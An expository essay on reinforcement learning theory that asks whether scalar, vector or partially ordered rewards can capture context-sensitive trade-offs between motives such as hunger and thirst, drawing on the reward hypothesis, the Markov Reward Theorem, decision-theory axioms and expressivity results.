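# Can scalar or partially ordered rewards support context-sensitive choice between competing motives?

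## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns how to behave from the consequences of its actions. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, or a model of an animal. A numerical signal, the reward, measures how well the agent is doing at each moment, and the agent learns to act in whatever way brings the most reward over time. Computer scientists and cognitive scientists both use this framework to study goal-directed behaviour.

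Most agents have several motives. An animal needs food and water and must avoid injury, and a self-driving car has to be safe, quick and comfortable. Which motive should take priority depends on the circumstances, such as whether the animal is hungry or thirsty. The standard reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, however many motives the agent has. A partially ordered reward ranks only some outcomes against each other. The question is whether either kind of reward can support choices that depend on context. This is harder in circumstances the agent has never met, where nobody has taught it the right preference.

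The question comes from the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose can well be thought of as the maximisation of an expected sum of scalar rewards, which are single numbers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions that preferences must meet for it to hold. Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a different and bolder thesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), who work with several rewards at once, replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents with competing drives need more than one number.

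### States, actions and returns

At each step, the agent observes the state, which is a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that specifies, for every state, either an action or a probability for each available action.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the next and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. The value of a policy is the expected return for an agent that follows it. In the standard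 problem, learning means finding a policy with the highest value.

An environment has the Markov property when the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, regardless of earlier history. A decision problem of this kind is called a Markov decision process. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the latest state and action. Some goals are hard to express with such a reward. Murphy points out that in the video game Minecraft, a single moment of play may not show whether the agent has sheared a sheep to get wool, so one team trained a reward model that takes a sequence of recent frames as input. Another remedy is to enlarge the state to include whatever part of the history matters.

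Silver and colleagues define the agent as only the part that makes decisions, so even its own body belongs to the environment. On this view, hunger is a feature of the state, and a Markov reward may depend on it. If a designer leaves hunger out of the state, the same meal earns the same reward whether the agent is hungry or full.

### One number, several numbers, or a partial ranking

A scalar reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. It ranks all policies from a given starting state in a single order, since the value of one policy is always greater than, equal to or less than the value of another. If the agent has several motives, they have already been combined when it receives the number.

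A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and a scalar reward is the special case with a single entry. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that receive vector rewards, so the return and the value of a policy are also lists. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) first compares these lists by Pareto dominance, under which one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Very often neither dominates, because each is better at something. The agent then needs a scalarisation (much of the literature calls it a utility function), which is a rule that turns the list into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies each entry by a positive weight for how much that objective counts and adds up the results. The weights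 sum to 1.

A partially ordered reward starts from rankings instead of amounts. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, consider an expert who compares two stretches of an agent's behaviour and can give any of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Incomparability is the natural answer when one car drives faster, the other drives more safely, and the expert will not rank either above the other. This differs from indifference, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with an apple and a banana that would satisfy someone equally well. Their example of having no preference at all involves virtues such as justice and mercy. Methods that learn from human comparisons commonly discard incomparable pairs, treating them as a failure by the expert.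 Drago and colleagues keep them, on the grounds that a refusal to rank shows where two objectives conflict.

Any vector reward yields a partial order through Pareto dominance. Drago and colleagues do the reverse, inferring from an expert's comparisons a vector reward that could have produced them, though they have to assume that the number of objectives is known. A partial order doesn't specify how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another, and that amount changes when an animal goes from hungry to thirsty.

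### Food and water

For example, an animal might choose between option X, which gives 3 units of food and 1 of water, and option Y, which gives 1 of food and 3 of water. When it is hungry, food has a weight of 0.8 and water 0.2, so X scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and Y scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. When it is thirsty, the weights are reversed, so X scores 1.4 and Y scores 2.6.

| Need state | Weights (food, water) | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
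|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | X |
| Thirsty | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | Y |
| Somewhat hungrier than thirsty | 0.6, 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | X |

If each option has one fixed number, no pair of numbers can produce both choices, because the hungry choice requires X's number to be larger and the thirsty choice requires Y's to be larger. Assigning a number to each combination of option and need state solves this problem. The four numbers in the first two rows of the table produce both choices, and they are still scalar rewards. But if the agent only stores them in a lookup table, it has no entry for an animal that is somewhat hungrier than thirsty, and the four numbers don't determine which option it should choose in that state.

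An agent can easily handle the third row if it stores the two amounts for each option and has a rule for setting the weights. One such rule gives each motive a weight equal to its share of the animal's total shortfall. An animal short of 8 units of food and 2 of water gets weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while one short of 6 and 4 gets 0.6 and 0.4, and chooses X. The agent needs the rule as much as the amounts, because an agent that had merely memorised one pair of weights for hunger and another for thirst would handle the new state no better than the agent with the lookup table.

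A scalar reward can represent the third row, since the 2.2 in the table is a single number that an agent could receive as its reward. But the agent cannot work out the amounts of food and water from that number. For example, an option Z with 2 units of food and 5 of water is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 to a hungry animal, exactly as much as X. To a thirsty animal, Z is worth 4.4 and X is worth 1.4. An agent that knew the two options only by their scores when hungry could not tell them apart when it became thirsty.

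Pareto dominance does not rank X against Y in any need state, because X has more food and Y has more water. It ranks Z above Y because Z has more of both. This ranking requires no weights and holds however hungry or thirsty the animal becomes.

### Representing, learning and generalising

Three questions about a reward format are easy to confuse. The first is whether the format can represent the choices, meaning that some assignment of numbers or some ranking produces X in hunger and Y in thirst. The second is whether an agent could learn that assignment or ranking from data it can realistically get. The third is whether what the agent has learned gives the right answer in contexts that were missing from the data. The lookup table can represent the choices and, with two options and two need states, is quick to learn, but it fails to generalise.

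Learning can fail even where the format is rich enough. Suppose an observer knows the amounts of food and water in each option and watches the animal choose X over Y while hungry. With a food weight of *w*, X scores 1 + 2*w* and Y scores 3 − 2*w*, so the observer learns only that *w* is greater than one half. Weights of 0.55 and 0.95 both fit the observation, but Z ranks above X with the first and below X with the second. The observer therefore cannot predict whether the hungry animal would choose Z over X. Observing more choices, between options selected to narrow the range of *w*, would resolve this.

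Whether a reward can represent a set of choices is also a separate question from how well an agent trained on it generalises. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes what a way of writing down goals can express from what it makes easy, such as computing a good policy, combining goals or carrying them over to new situations. Its example is distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of returns it might receive instead of only the average. If the agent still chooses by the average, learning the distribution does not expand the preferences it can express, but it can help the agent generalise. So a proof that a scalar reward can express some set of choices does not establish how well an agent trained on that reward will cope with a new context, and poor performance by such an agent in a new context does not establish that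 scalar rewards cannot represent the right choice there.

A scalar format also does not limit an agent to a lookup table. Murphy describes the alternative of approximating the function with a model that has adjustable parameters, often a neural network. A network that takes the animal's shortfalls as inputs and outputs one score per option might well interpolate sensibly between hungry and thirsty. Whether it does must be tested, and will depend on the network and on the need states in its training data. Murphy also distinguishes generalising across the states of one decision problem from generalising across different problems. If hunger is part of the state, a new degree of hunger requires only the first kind. If an agent passes to a new owner with different priorities, it has, in effect, a new reward function and so a new problem.

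### Four kinds of context

Context means whatever changes how an agent should rank its motives, and hunger is one example. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) remarks in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that choosing the right rule for combining objectives often depends on context. That context can come from at least four sources.

The food-and-water example involves internal needs. Needs also differ in urgency. Vamplew and colleagues observe that an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days.

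Outside circumstances can change an agent's priorities even when its own condition stays the same. Hayes and colleagues describe a traveller who must balance time, cost, comfort and reliability, and who may want a different balance on the day of an important meeting.

A person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. A hungry but polite guest who would rather not take the largest slice of cake chooses a small slice over a medium one when those are the only two, but takes the medium when there is also a large one. The guest's ranking of small and medium reverses although neither slice has changed. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this reversal if the weights on appetite and manners are fixed and each slice satisfies them by fixed amounts, because each slice then gets the same score whatever else is on the plate. Either the weights or the amounts would have to depend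 on the menu.

Finally, the right choice depends on whose judgement counts. In Hayes and colleagues' reservoir example, farmers downstream want the operator to store water for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake kept low enough to avoid floods. The right policy for a given water level therefore depends on whose weights the operator adopts. With an artificial agent, the goals it pursues may belong to its designer rather than to the agent, a case that Bowling and colleagues treat separately.

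These contexts also differ in how easily the agent can observe them. An animal senses its own thirst, whereas a machine may have to infer what its user cares about from a few remarks. Technical definitions of "context" also differ in whether the agent can observe it. In what Murphy calls a contextual Markov decision process, the context is a hidden, fixed quantity that affects both the rewards and how the environment behaves. In a contextual bandit, a simpler problem in which actions don't affect later situations, the agent sees the context before each choice.

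## What a single number can represent

The argument for scalar reward has four steps. A designer first writes whatever affects the ranking of motives into the agent's state or history. If the agent's preferences over histories then meet four conditions from decision theory, a numerical utility represents them. The reward for each step is the change in utility it causes. Under a fifth condition, that reward depends only on the latest step. The mathematics is secure, and Bowling and colleagues have published a version of their main theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. People dispute how freely a designer may write context into the state, and whether reasonable goals meet the conditions.

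### Writing the context into the state

In the food-and-water example, a separate number for each combination of option and need state was enough to produce both the choice made when hungry and the choice made when thirsty. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue against the reward hypothesis on biological grounds, but they accept that weights that vary with context can be included in the state, so having several drives does not by itself refute the hypothesis.

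When the relevant context is in the past, the agent needs a memory. One common kind is a reward machine, which moves between a finite number of internal states as events occur and gives rewards accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which the machine gives a reward of 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The reward depends on history, but it becomes Markov once the machine's internal state is included in the agent's state.

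*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that standard reward machines handle only the patterns that a finite-state device can recognise, which excludes open-ended counting. The rule "drink exactly as often as you have eaten", with no upper limit on meals, would need a richer memory. Such memories exist, so in principle a designer can write almost any context into the state, though this makes the state larger.

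The designer may also observe parts of the context that the agent cannot. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on the designer's observations. A robot waiter could then receive the right reward for bringing tea to a guest who dislikes coffee. But if the robot observes nothing about the guest, it cannot tell beforehand which drink will be rewarded.

### Four conditions on preferences

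The conditions apply to preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several possible histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based utility theory on these conditions in the 1940s. A foraging animal that finds berries, nuts or grubs can illustrate them.

Completeness requires the animal to rank every pair of lotteries. It may prefer berries to nuts, prefer nuts to berries, or be indifferent between them. (A later section deals with preferences that leave some pairs unranked.) Transitivity requires that if the animal prefers berries to nuts and nuts to grubs, it also prefers berries to grubs.

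Independence concerns choices with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the animal prefers berries to nuts. One path leads to berries if a coin lands heads and to a stream if it lands tails. Another leads to nuts on heads and to the same stream on tails. An animal that satisfies independence prefers the first path, whatever the bias of the coin, because the two paths differ only in what happens on heads.

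Continuity requires that if the animal prefers berries to nuts and nuts to grubs, there is some gamble between berries and grubs that it finds exactly as good as getting nuts for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function *u* ranks every lottery by its expected utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to build one. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose berries are the best outcome, and the animal is indifferent between nuts and a gamble with a 70% chance of berries and a 30% chance of the worst outcome. Nuts then get 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists. The scale is arbitrary, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no preference.

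### From a utility to a reward

The outcomes in this theorem can be entire histories. If *h* is the history so far and *t* is the next transition, meaning an observation together with the action that follows it, then Bowling and colleagues define the reward for *t* as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history *h* with *t* added at the end. Suppose an animal's day has utility 0 if it neither eats nor drinks, 5 if it eats once, 6 if it eats twice, and 9 if it eats and then drinks. The first meal earns a reward of 5, a second meal earns 1, and a drink after one meal earns 4. The rewards for eating and then drinking add up to 9, which is the utility of that history. The same holds for any history, because each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels.

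At this point the reward hypothesis is already true, trivially so according to Bowling and colleagues. A single number can represent a preference that shifts from food to water after a meal. But this reward depends on the entire history, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The four conditions also allow each history's utility to be unrelated to all the others, and with 10 possible transitions at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps.

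### When the reward can ignore the past

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, connects them. Write t·A for the lottery in which *t* happens first and lottery *A* follows. In terms of utilities, the condition is that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for every transition *t* and all lotteries *A* and *B*, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Putting the same event in front of two futures may therefore shrink the gap between them, by a factor that depends only on the event, but it may never reverse the ranking.

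Bowling and colleagues state the condition as indifference between two gambles, without mentioning utilities. Let *t* be an hour's wait with γ(t) = 1, so that each gamble uses a fair coin. In the first gamble, heads gives berries after the wait and tails gives grubs immediately. In the second, heads gives grubs after the wait and tails gives berries immediately. Both gambles carry the same chance of berries, grubs and waiting, so an animal that is indifferent between them does not mind whether the good meal or the bad one comes late. For a general γ(t), the chance of heads is 1/(1 + γ(t)) in both gambles.

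The Markov Reward Theorem then states that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a utility *u*, a reward *r* that depends only on the transition, and a discount γ that also depends only on the transition, such that expected utility ranks the lotteries, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The condition fixes γ, and the preferences fix *r* up to multiplication by a positive number. If there are 10 transitions, then 10 rewards and 10 discounts replace the 10²⁰ separate utilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh earlier derived the same reduction from a similar condition, memorylessness, under which the past never affects how the agent ranks futures. Their version allows discounts greater than 1.

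The fifth condition can fail when licking salt changes the animal's preference from berries to water and transitions record only what it consumes. The formula would require the positive gap u(salt·water) − u(salt·berries) to equal γ(salt) times the negative gap u(water) − u(berries). No discount between 0 and 1 makes them equal, so no Markov reward represents the animal's preferences. Including thirst in the observation removes the conflict, because drinking water while thirsty and drinking it while not thirsty become different transitions with their own rewards. The Markov property therefore depends on the designer putting the right context into the state. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out, anyone who uses a Markov reward assumes all five conditions hold for the goal and should ask whether they suit it.

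### Menus, norms and how finely to divide outcomes

Context is harder to handle when it consists of the other options on offer. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a diner politely takes nothing when a single apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. As with the polite guest and the cake, fixed utilities cannot produce both choices.

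In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The wider menu reveals that people take cocaine in the house. Suppose tea in a drug-free house is worth 1, staying at home 0, and tea in a house where people take cocaine −1. The person should accept the plain invitation if they think the house is more likely than not to be drug-free, and should refuse once cocaine is on the menu. Their utilities are ordinary and fixed, and only their belief about the house changes.

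The apple example needs a different solution. Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option the person may not take from it. The diner always ranks an apple above nothing, but chooses only from the options the norm permits. A reinforcement learner can do much the same by including the menu in its state, so that taking the last apple earns a different reward from taking one of two.

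Both repairs are too permissive. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on where the norm comes from, and a norm that forbids everything a person did not choose will fit any behaviour. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem for decision theory generally, with an example that Mamou (2018) examines in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. Maurice replies that there are four outcomes rather than three, because staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. His ranking, from best to worst, is home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering. This ranking is transitive,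 but if anyone may always split outcomes in this way, transitivity rules out no preferences.

The claim that a scalar reward can represent any context-sensitive choice becomes unfalsifiable, and useless for predicting choices in new contexts, if the same option counts as a different outcome in each menu. Ten options form 1,013 different menus of two or more. A fixed ranking of the ten determines the choice from every menu, and a single contrary choice would refute it. If outcomes differ by menu, a reward function can fit any pattern of choices, so seeing the choices from 1,012 menus does not help to predict the choice from the last.

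Broome proposed two solutions. Two outcomes might count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, Maurice may draw whatever distinctions he likes, but rationality requires him to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Both go beyond the axioms by restricting what a person may rationally want. James Dreier proposed a milder test, asking Maurice whether he would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, even though no actual choice offers him that pair. Mamou objects that someone else might have the same circle of preferences because turning down home for Rome makes her homesick. Her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, although she may fail Dreier's test. In Mamou's view, decision theory takes the description of the options as given, and judging that description requires a separate theory.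 Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticises attempts to rescue the axioms by redescribing outcomes.

Philip Pettit's proposal, which Mamou also discusses, is the most useful for predicting choices in new contexts. Pettit argued that people's preferences attach to the properties of options, such as being filling or being rude, and not to options as wholes. An observer who knows that the diner cares about having fruit and about not taking the last of anything can predict what the diner will do with a basket containing one pear. The proposal allows this prediction because it limits which differences between contexts matter, and none of the five conditions does that.

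### Food within a risk budget

The conditions themselves are the other weak point. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that must gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget. In reinforcement learning, this is a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity within a limit. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk of injury and the animal has three places to go.

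| Place | Expected food | Risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |
| Hedge | 2 | 6% |
| Open field | 6 | 15% |

The animal prefers the hedge to the field, because the field exceeds the budget. If a fair coin sends it to the burrow half the time, choosing the hedge gives 1 unit of food at 3% risk, and choosing the field gives 3 units at 7.5%. Both mixtures are within the budget, so the animal now prefers the one with the field. This reversal violates independence, because both mixtures add the burrow in the same proportion.

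Continuity fails too. If a riverbank offers 5 units of food at exactly 10% risk, the animal prefers the riverbank to the hedge and the hedge to the field. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between the riverbank and the field to be exactly as good as the hedge, but no such gamble exists. Any chance of the field, however small, pushes the expected risk above 10% and makes the gamble worse than the hedge. With no chance of the field, the gamble is just the riverbank, which is better than the hedge.

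With the three places in the table, the animal does best by visiting the field two-thirds of the time and staying in the burrow for the rest, which yields 4 units of food at exactly 10% risk. A scalar reward could subtract a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk. If the penalty is 0.4 units of food, the field and the burrow both score 0 and the hedge scores −0.4, so the ideal mixture is among the best policies, but so is going to the field every time, at 15% risk. With a smaller penalty the animal should always choose the field, and with a larger one it should never leave the burrow. No size of penalty makes the right mixture the only best policy, because a mixture's score is always the weighted average of the scores of its parts.

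How far this counts against scalar reward depends on whether anyone has a goal of this form. Hamidi and Deacon base the budget on the lethal limits of physiological variables. But a lethal limit on body temperature applies to the temperature itself, not to an average risk over possible days. A designer can include the temperature in the state and attach a heavy loss to crossing the limit, and that goal satisfies independence. The counterexample needs a limit on an expectation. An engineer who has to keep a fleet's accident rate below a set figure has such a goal, but it is less clear that an animal does.

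### Strict priorities

Some goals satisfy independence and violate only continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity, lotteries still have expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list is.

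*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple case in which representing an agent's preferences takes two numbers rather than one. Under a condition the paper calls Safety First, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. Suppose also that the preferences are complete, transitive and independent over all lotteries, that they are continuous over the safe ones, and that at least two safe outcomes are not equally good. Preferences meet all these requirements if and only if they can be represented by a two-entry utility that assigns (0, u′) to each safe outcome, where u′ is an ordinary scalar utility, and (−1, 0) to the unsafe outcome. The first entry for a lottery is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The agent minimises that probability and uses ordinary expected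 utility to break ties.

Suppose an agent prefers safe lottery A to safe lottery B. Continuity fails because adding any chance of disaster to A, however small, makes it worse than B. In an illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has a few steps to cross a small map on which some moves carry a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. From one starting point, it gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. Because independence still holds, such an agent always has a deterministic best policy that is the same for every starting state, as with scalar rewards, provided the discounts are below 1. Constrained problems do not always have such a policy.

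A strict priority can be a poor model of competing motives because the lower-ranked motive affects a choice only when the options tie on the higher-ranked one. A starving animal with this utility would refuse any amount of food that raised its risk of disaster by one in a million. Exact ties are rare in a complicated environment, so food would seldom affect its choices. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that should never be traded against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon.

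They also accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if no two policies differ in total reward by more than 100, and any two that differ in risk of disaster differ by at least 0.001, then a penalty of more than 100,000 for disaster ranks the policies as the strict priority does. The same penalty might not preserve that ranking in a new environment. If the risks there differed by only 0.00001, the penalty would lower the riskier policy's expected reward by only about 1 unit more, and the agent would accept the extra risk for any larger gain.

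### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, took a different approach. They started from a description of the desired behaviour in a particular environment and asked whether any Markov reward would produce it. The description can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The environment has finitely many states and actions and a given discount factor, and the policies choose one definite action in each state. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if, from the starting state, they all have the highest possible value and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues proved that for each of the three kinds of description there are some environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. (The informal restatement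 by Abel and Ho is stronger, since it puts such a task in every finite environment.)

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and translates easily into food and water. An animal visits one site every morning and another every evening. Each site has both food and water, but the animal has time for only one of them per visit. It needs both each day, so the acceptable policies are food in the morning and water in the evening, or the reverse. Choosing food at both sites or water at both is unacceptable.

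If the reward depends only on the site and the action, the value of a policy is a morning contribution plus an evening contribution. Together, the two acceptable policies use each of the four possible contributions once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies reach the highest possible value, both unacceptable ones must reach it as well. The weaker requirement that the acceptable policies only beat the unacceptable ones cannot be met either, because the acceptable pair would then have a higher total.

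The limitation comes from the state, not from using a single number. The animal's evening preference depends on what it did in the morning, and a state that records only the site omits this. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. If the state also records the morning's choice, a reward of 1 for choosing the other thing in the evening solves the problem.

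Abel and colleagues give a second type of counterexample, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but they also lead to identical histories, so it is hard to see why anyone would rank one above the other.

Such failures also occur in cases that weren't designed to produce them. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. An efficient algorithm based on linear programming either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

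They also show that a different reward may express a task in each of several environments, even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a reward that works in all the environments it might face.

### Thresholds in place of a maximum

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asked whether a vector reward can do better than a scalar one. Every acceptable policy has to reach a minimum total on each component of the reward but no longer has to be optimal, and every unacceptable policy has to miss at least one minimum.

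The exact conditions use a list of how often, after discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. Under any Markov reward, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the entries in this list. A vector reward with suitable minimums exists if and only if no unacceptable policy's list is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' lists. It never needs more components than there are unacceptable policies. A scalar reward with a single minimum exists if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable lists equals any weighted average of the unacceptable ones. Miura also showed that a vector reward exists if all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same list as an unacceptable one.

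In the two-site example, the two acceptable lists have the same average as the two unacceptable ones, so no scalar reward with a single minimum works. Miura's solution to the original food-and-water version rewards each drink with (1, −1) and each meal with (0, 0), and sets the minimums at 2 and −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first total is 10 for always drinking, about 5.3 for drinking only in the morning, about 4.7 for drinking only in the evening, and 0 for never drinking. A policy meets both minimums if its first total is between 2 and 8, which is true of only the two acceptable policies.

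The second component here is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. The rule for using the reward has changed, and it now accepts a moderate amount of water, whereas maximisation would push for as much or as little as possible. An agent that received only the first number and aimed for a total between 2 and 8 would do equally well. The example therefore shows a limit of maximising a reward more than a limit of representing it with a single number.

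### Which combinations of objectives reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They ask when a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, can replace the several rewards and the rule. The new reward must rank all policies in the same order as the rule does. Requiring it only to make one chosen policy optimal would make the question trivial, because some Markov reward does so for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They require the full order because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

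By this standard, one reward can replace several if and only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum with fixed weights. The table gives the result for four other rules and the exceptional cases in which a single reward is enough.

| Rule for ranking policies | When one Markov reward can replace it |
|---|---|
| Strict order of priority among the objectives | Only if no two of the rewards are independent, meaning that each pair ranks all policies identically or in exactly opposite orders, or includes a reward that treats all policies alike |
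| Highest score on the worst objective | Only if the same objective is the worst one for every policy |
| Number of objectives that reach their thresholds | Only if each threshold is one that all policies reach or none does |
| Best score on one objective, subject to a minimum on another | Only if both objectives rank all policies identically, or every policy reaches the minimum, or no policy exceeds it |

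A Markov reward cannot capture the rule of raising the worst objective unless the state includes a running total for each objective. Suppose each action earns either food or water, and the agent wants to make its smaller total as large as possible. Its best action depends on how much of each it has already collected, but a Markov reward always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. A later section covers the uses of non-linear rules like this one.

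The theorem covers only rules that depend solely on a policy's expected return on each objective over its whole course. It does not rule out weights that change with the animal's needs. If a reward gives food a weight of 0.8 while the animal is hungry and 0.2 while it is thirsty, the policy's value depends on when the food arrives as well as the total amount, so the theorem does not apply. This is an ordinary Markov reward if the state includes hunger and thirst.

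### What an existence proof leaves open

These theorems all take the preferences as given. The Markov Reward Theorem starts from a ranking of all lotteries over possible histories, including histories in contexts that nobody has met, and shows that a reward can encode that ranking. It cannot be used to work out what an animal should choose when it is somewhat hungrier than thirsty, how many observed choices a learner needs, or whether a reward that fits those choices will correctly predict the next one.

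Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics, treating reward numbers as syntax and the preferences they express as semantics, or meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and many different reward functions express the same preferences. Abel and Ho also distinguish combining goals from combining the behaviours that serve them. In their example, a rat has learned one route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

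Combining goals is difficult because preferences within each goal determine its reward only up to scale. Suppose an agent has learned a food reward from choices between meals and a water reward from choices between drinks. Multiplying the food reward by ten would not change any choice between meals. The agent then faces the earlier options X (3 units of food, 1 of water) and Y (1 of food, 3 of water). If a unit of each earns the same reward, the options tie at 4. If food counts ten times as much, X wins by 31 to 13, and if water does, Y wins by the same margin. All three weightings fit what the agent has learned about each motive separately. The agent has to learn the exchange rate between food and water from choices in which the two conflict. If that rate changes with the context, the agent needs such choices from many contexts or a rule that connects them.

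## What it costs to learn every preference separately

Suppose an agent has five motives, and its need for each can be low, medium or high. This gives 3⁵ = 243 contexts, even if nothing else about its situation matters. With ten options, there are 45 pairs to compare in each context, so an agent that learned each preference separately would have to make 45 × 243 = 10,935 comparisons.

If its preferences within a context are transitive, the agent can skip many of these comparisons. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain. The agent may therefore need at least 22 comparisons to find the right order in one context, or 5,346 across all 243. Transitivity doesn't reduce the number further because it connects preferences only within a context, so the agent can't use its rankings in 242 contexts to infer the ranking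 in the last one.

A structured rule uses the same numbers in every context. It gives each of the ten options five numbers, one for how much the option serves each motive, for a total of 50. It also gives each motive three weights, one for each level of need, for a total of 15. To score an option, the rule multiplies each of its five numbers by that motive's weight at the current level of need, then adds the results. The rule can therefore rank the ten options in all 243 contexts using 65 numbers.

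A number takes more data to learn than a single preference. If the agent needs each number to one part in 256, the 65 numbers contain 520 bits of information. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so learning them all would take at least 520 comparisons, about a tenth of the 5,346 needed to learn every preference separately. The gap widens as the problem grows. A sixth motive triples the number of contexts but adds only 13 numbers to the rule, and an eleventh option adds 2,430 pairs but only five numbers.

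The reduction depends on three assumptions: an option serves each motive equally well in every context, a motive's weight depends only on the agent's need for that motive, and the contributions add up. Relaxing them means learning more numbers. If thirst makes dry food less attractive, the weight on food depends on two needs and takes nine values instead of three, for a total of 71 numbers. If every weight depended on all five needs, there would be 1,215 weights, and each new context would add five unknown weights.

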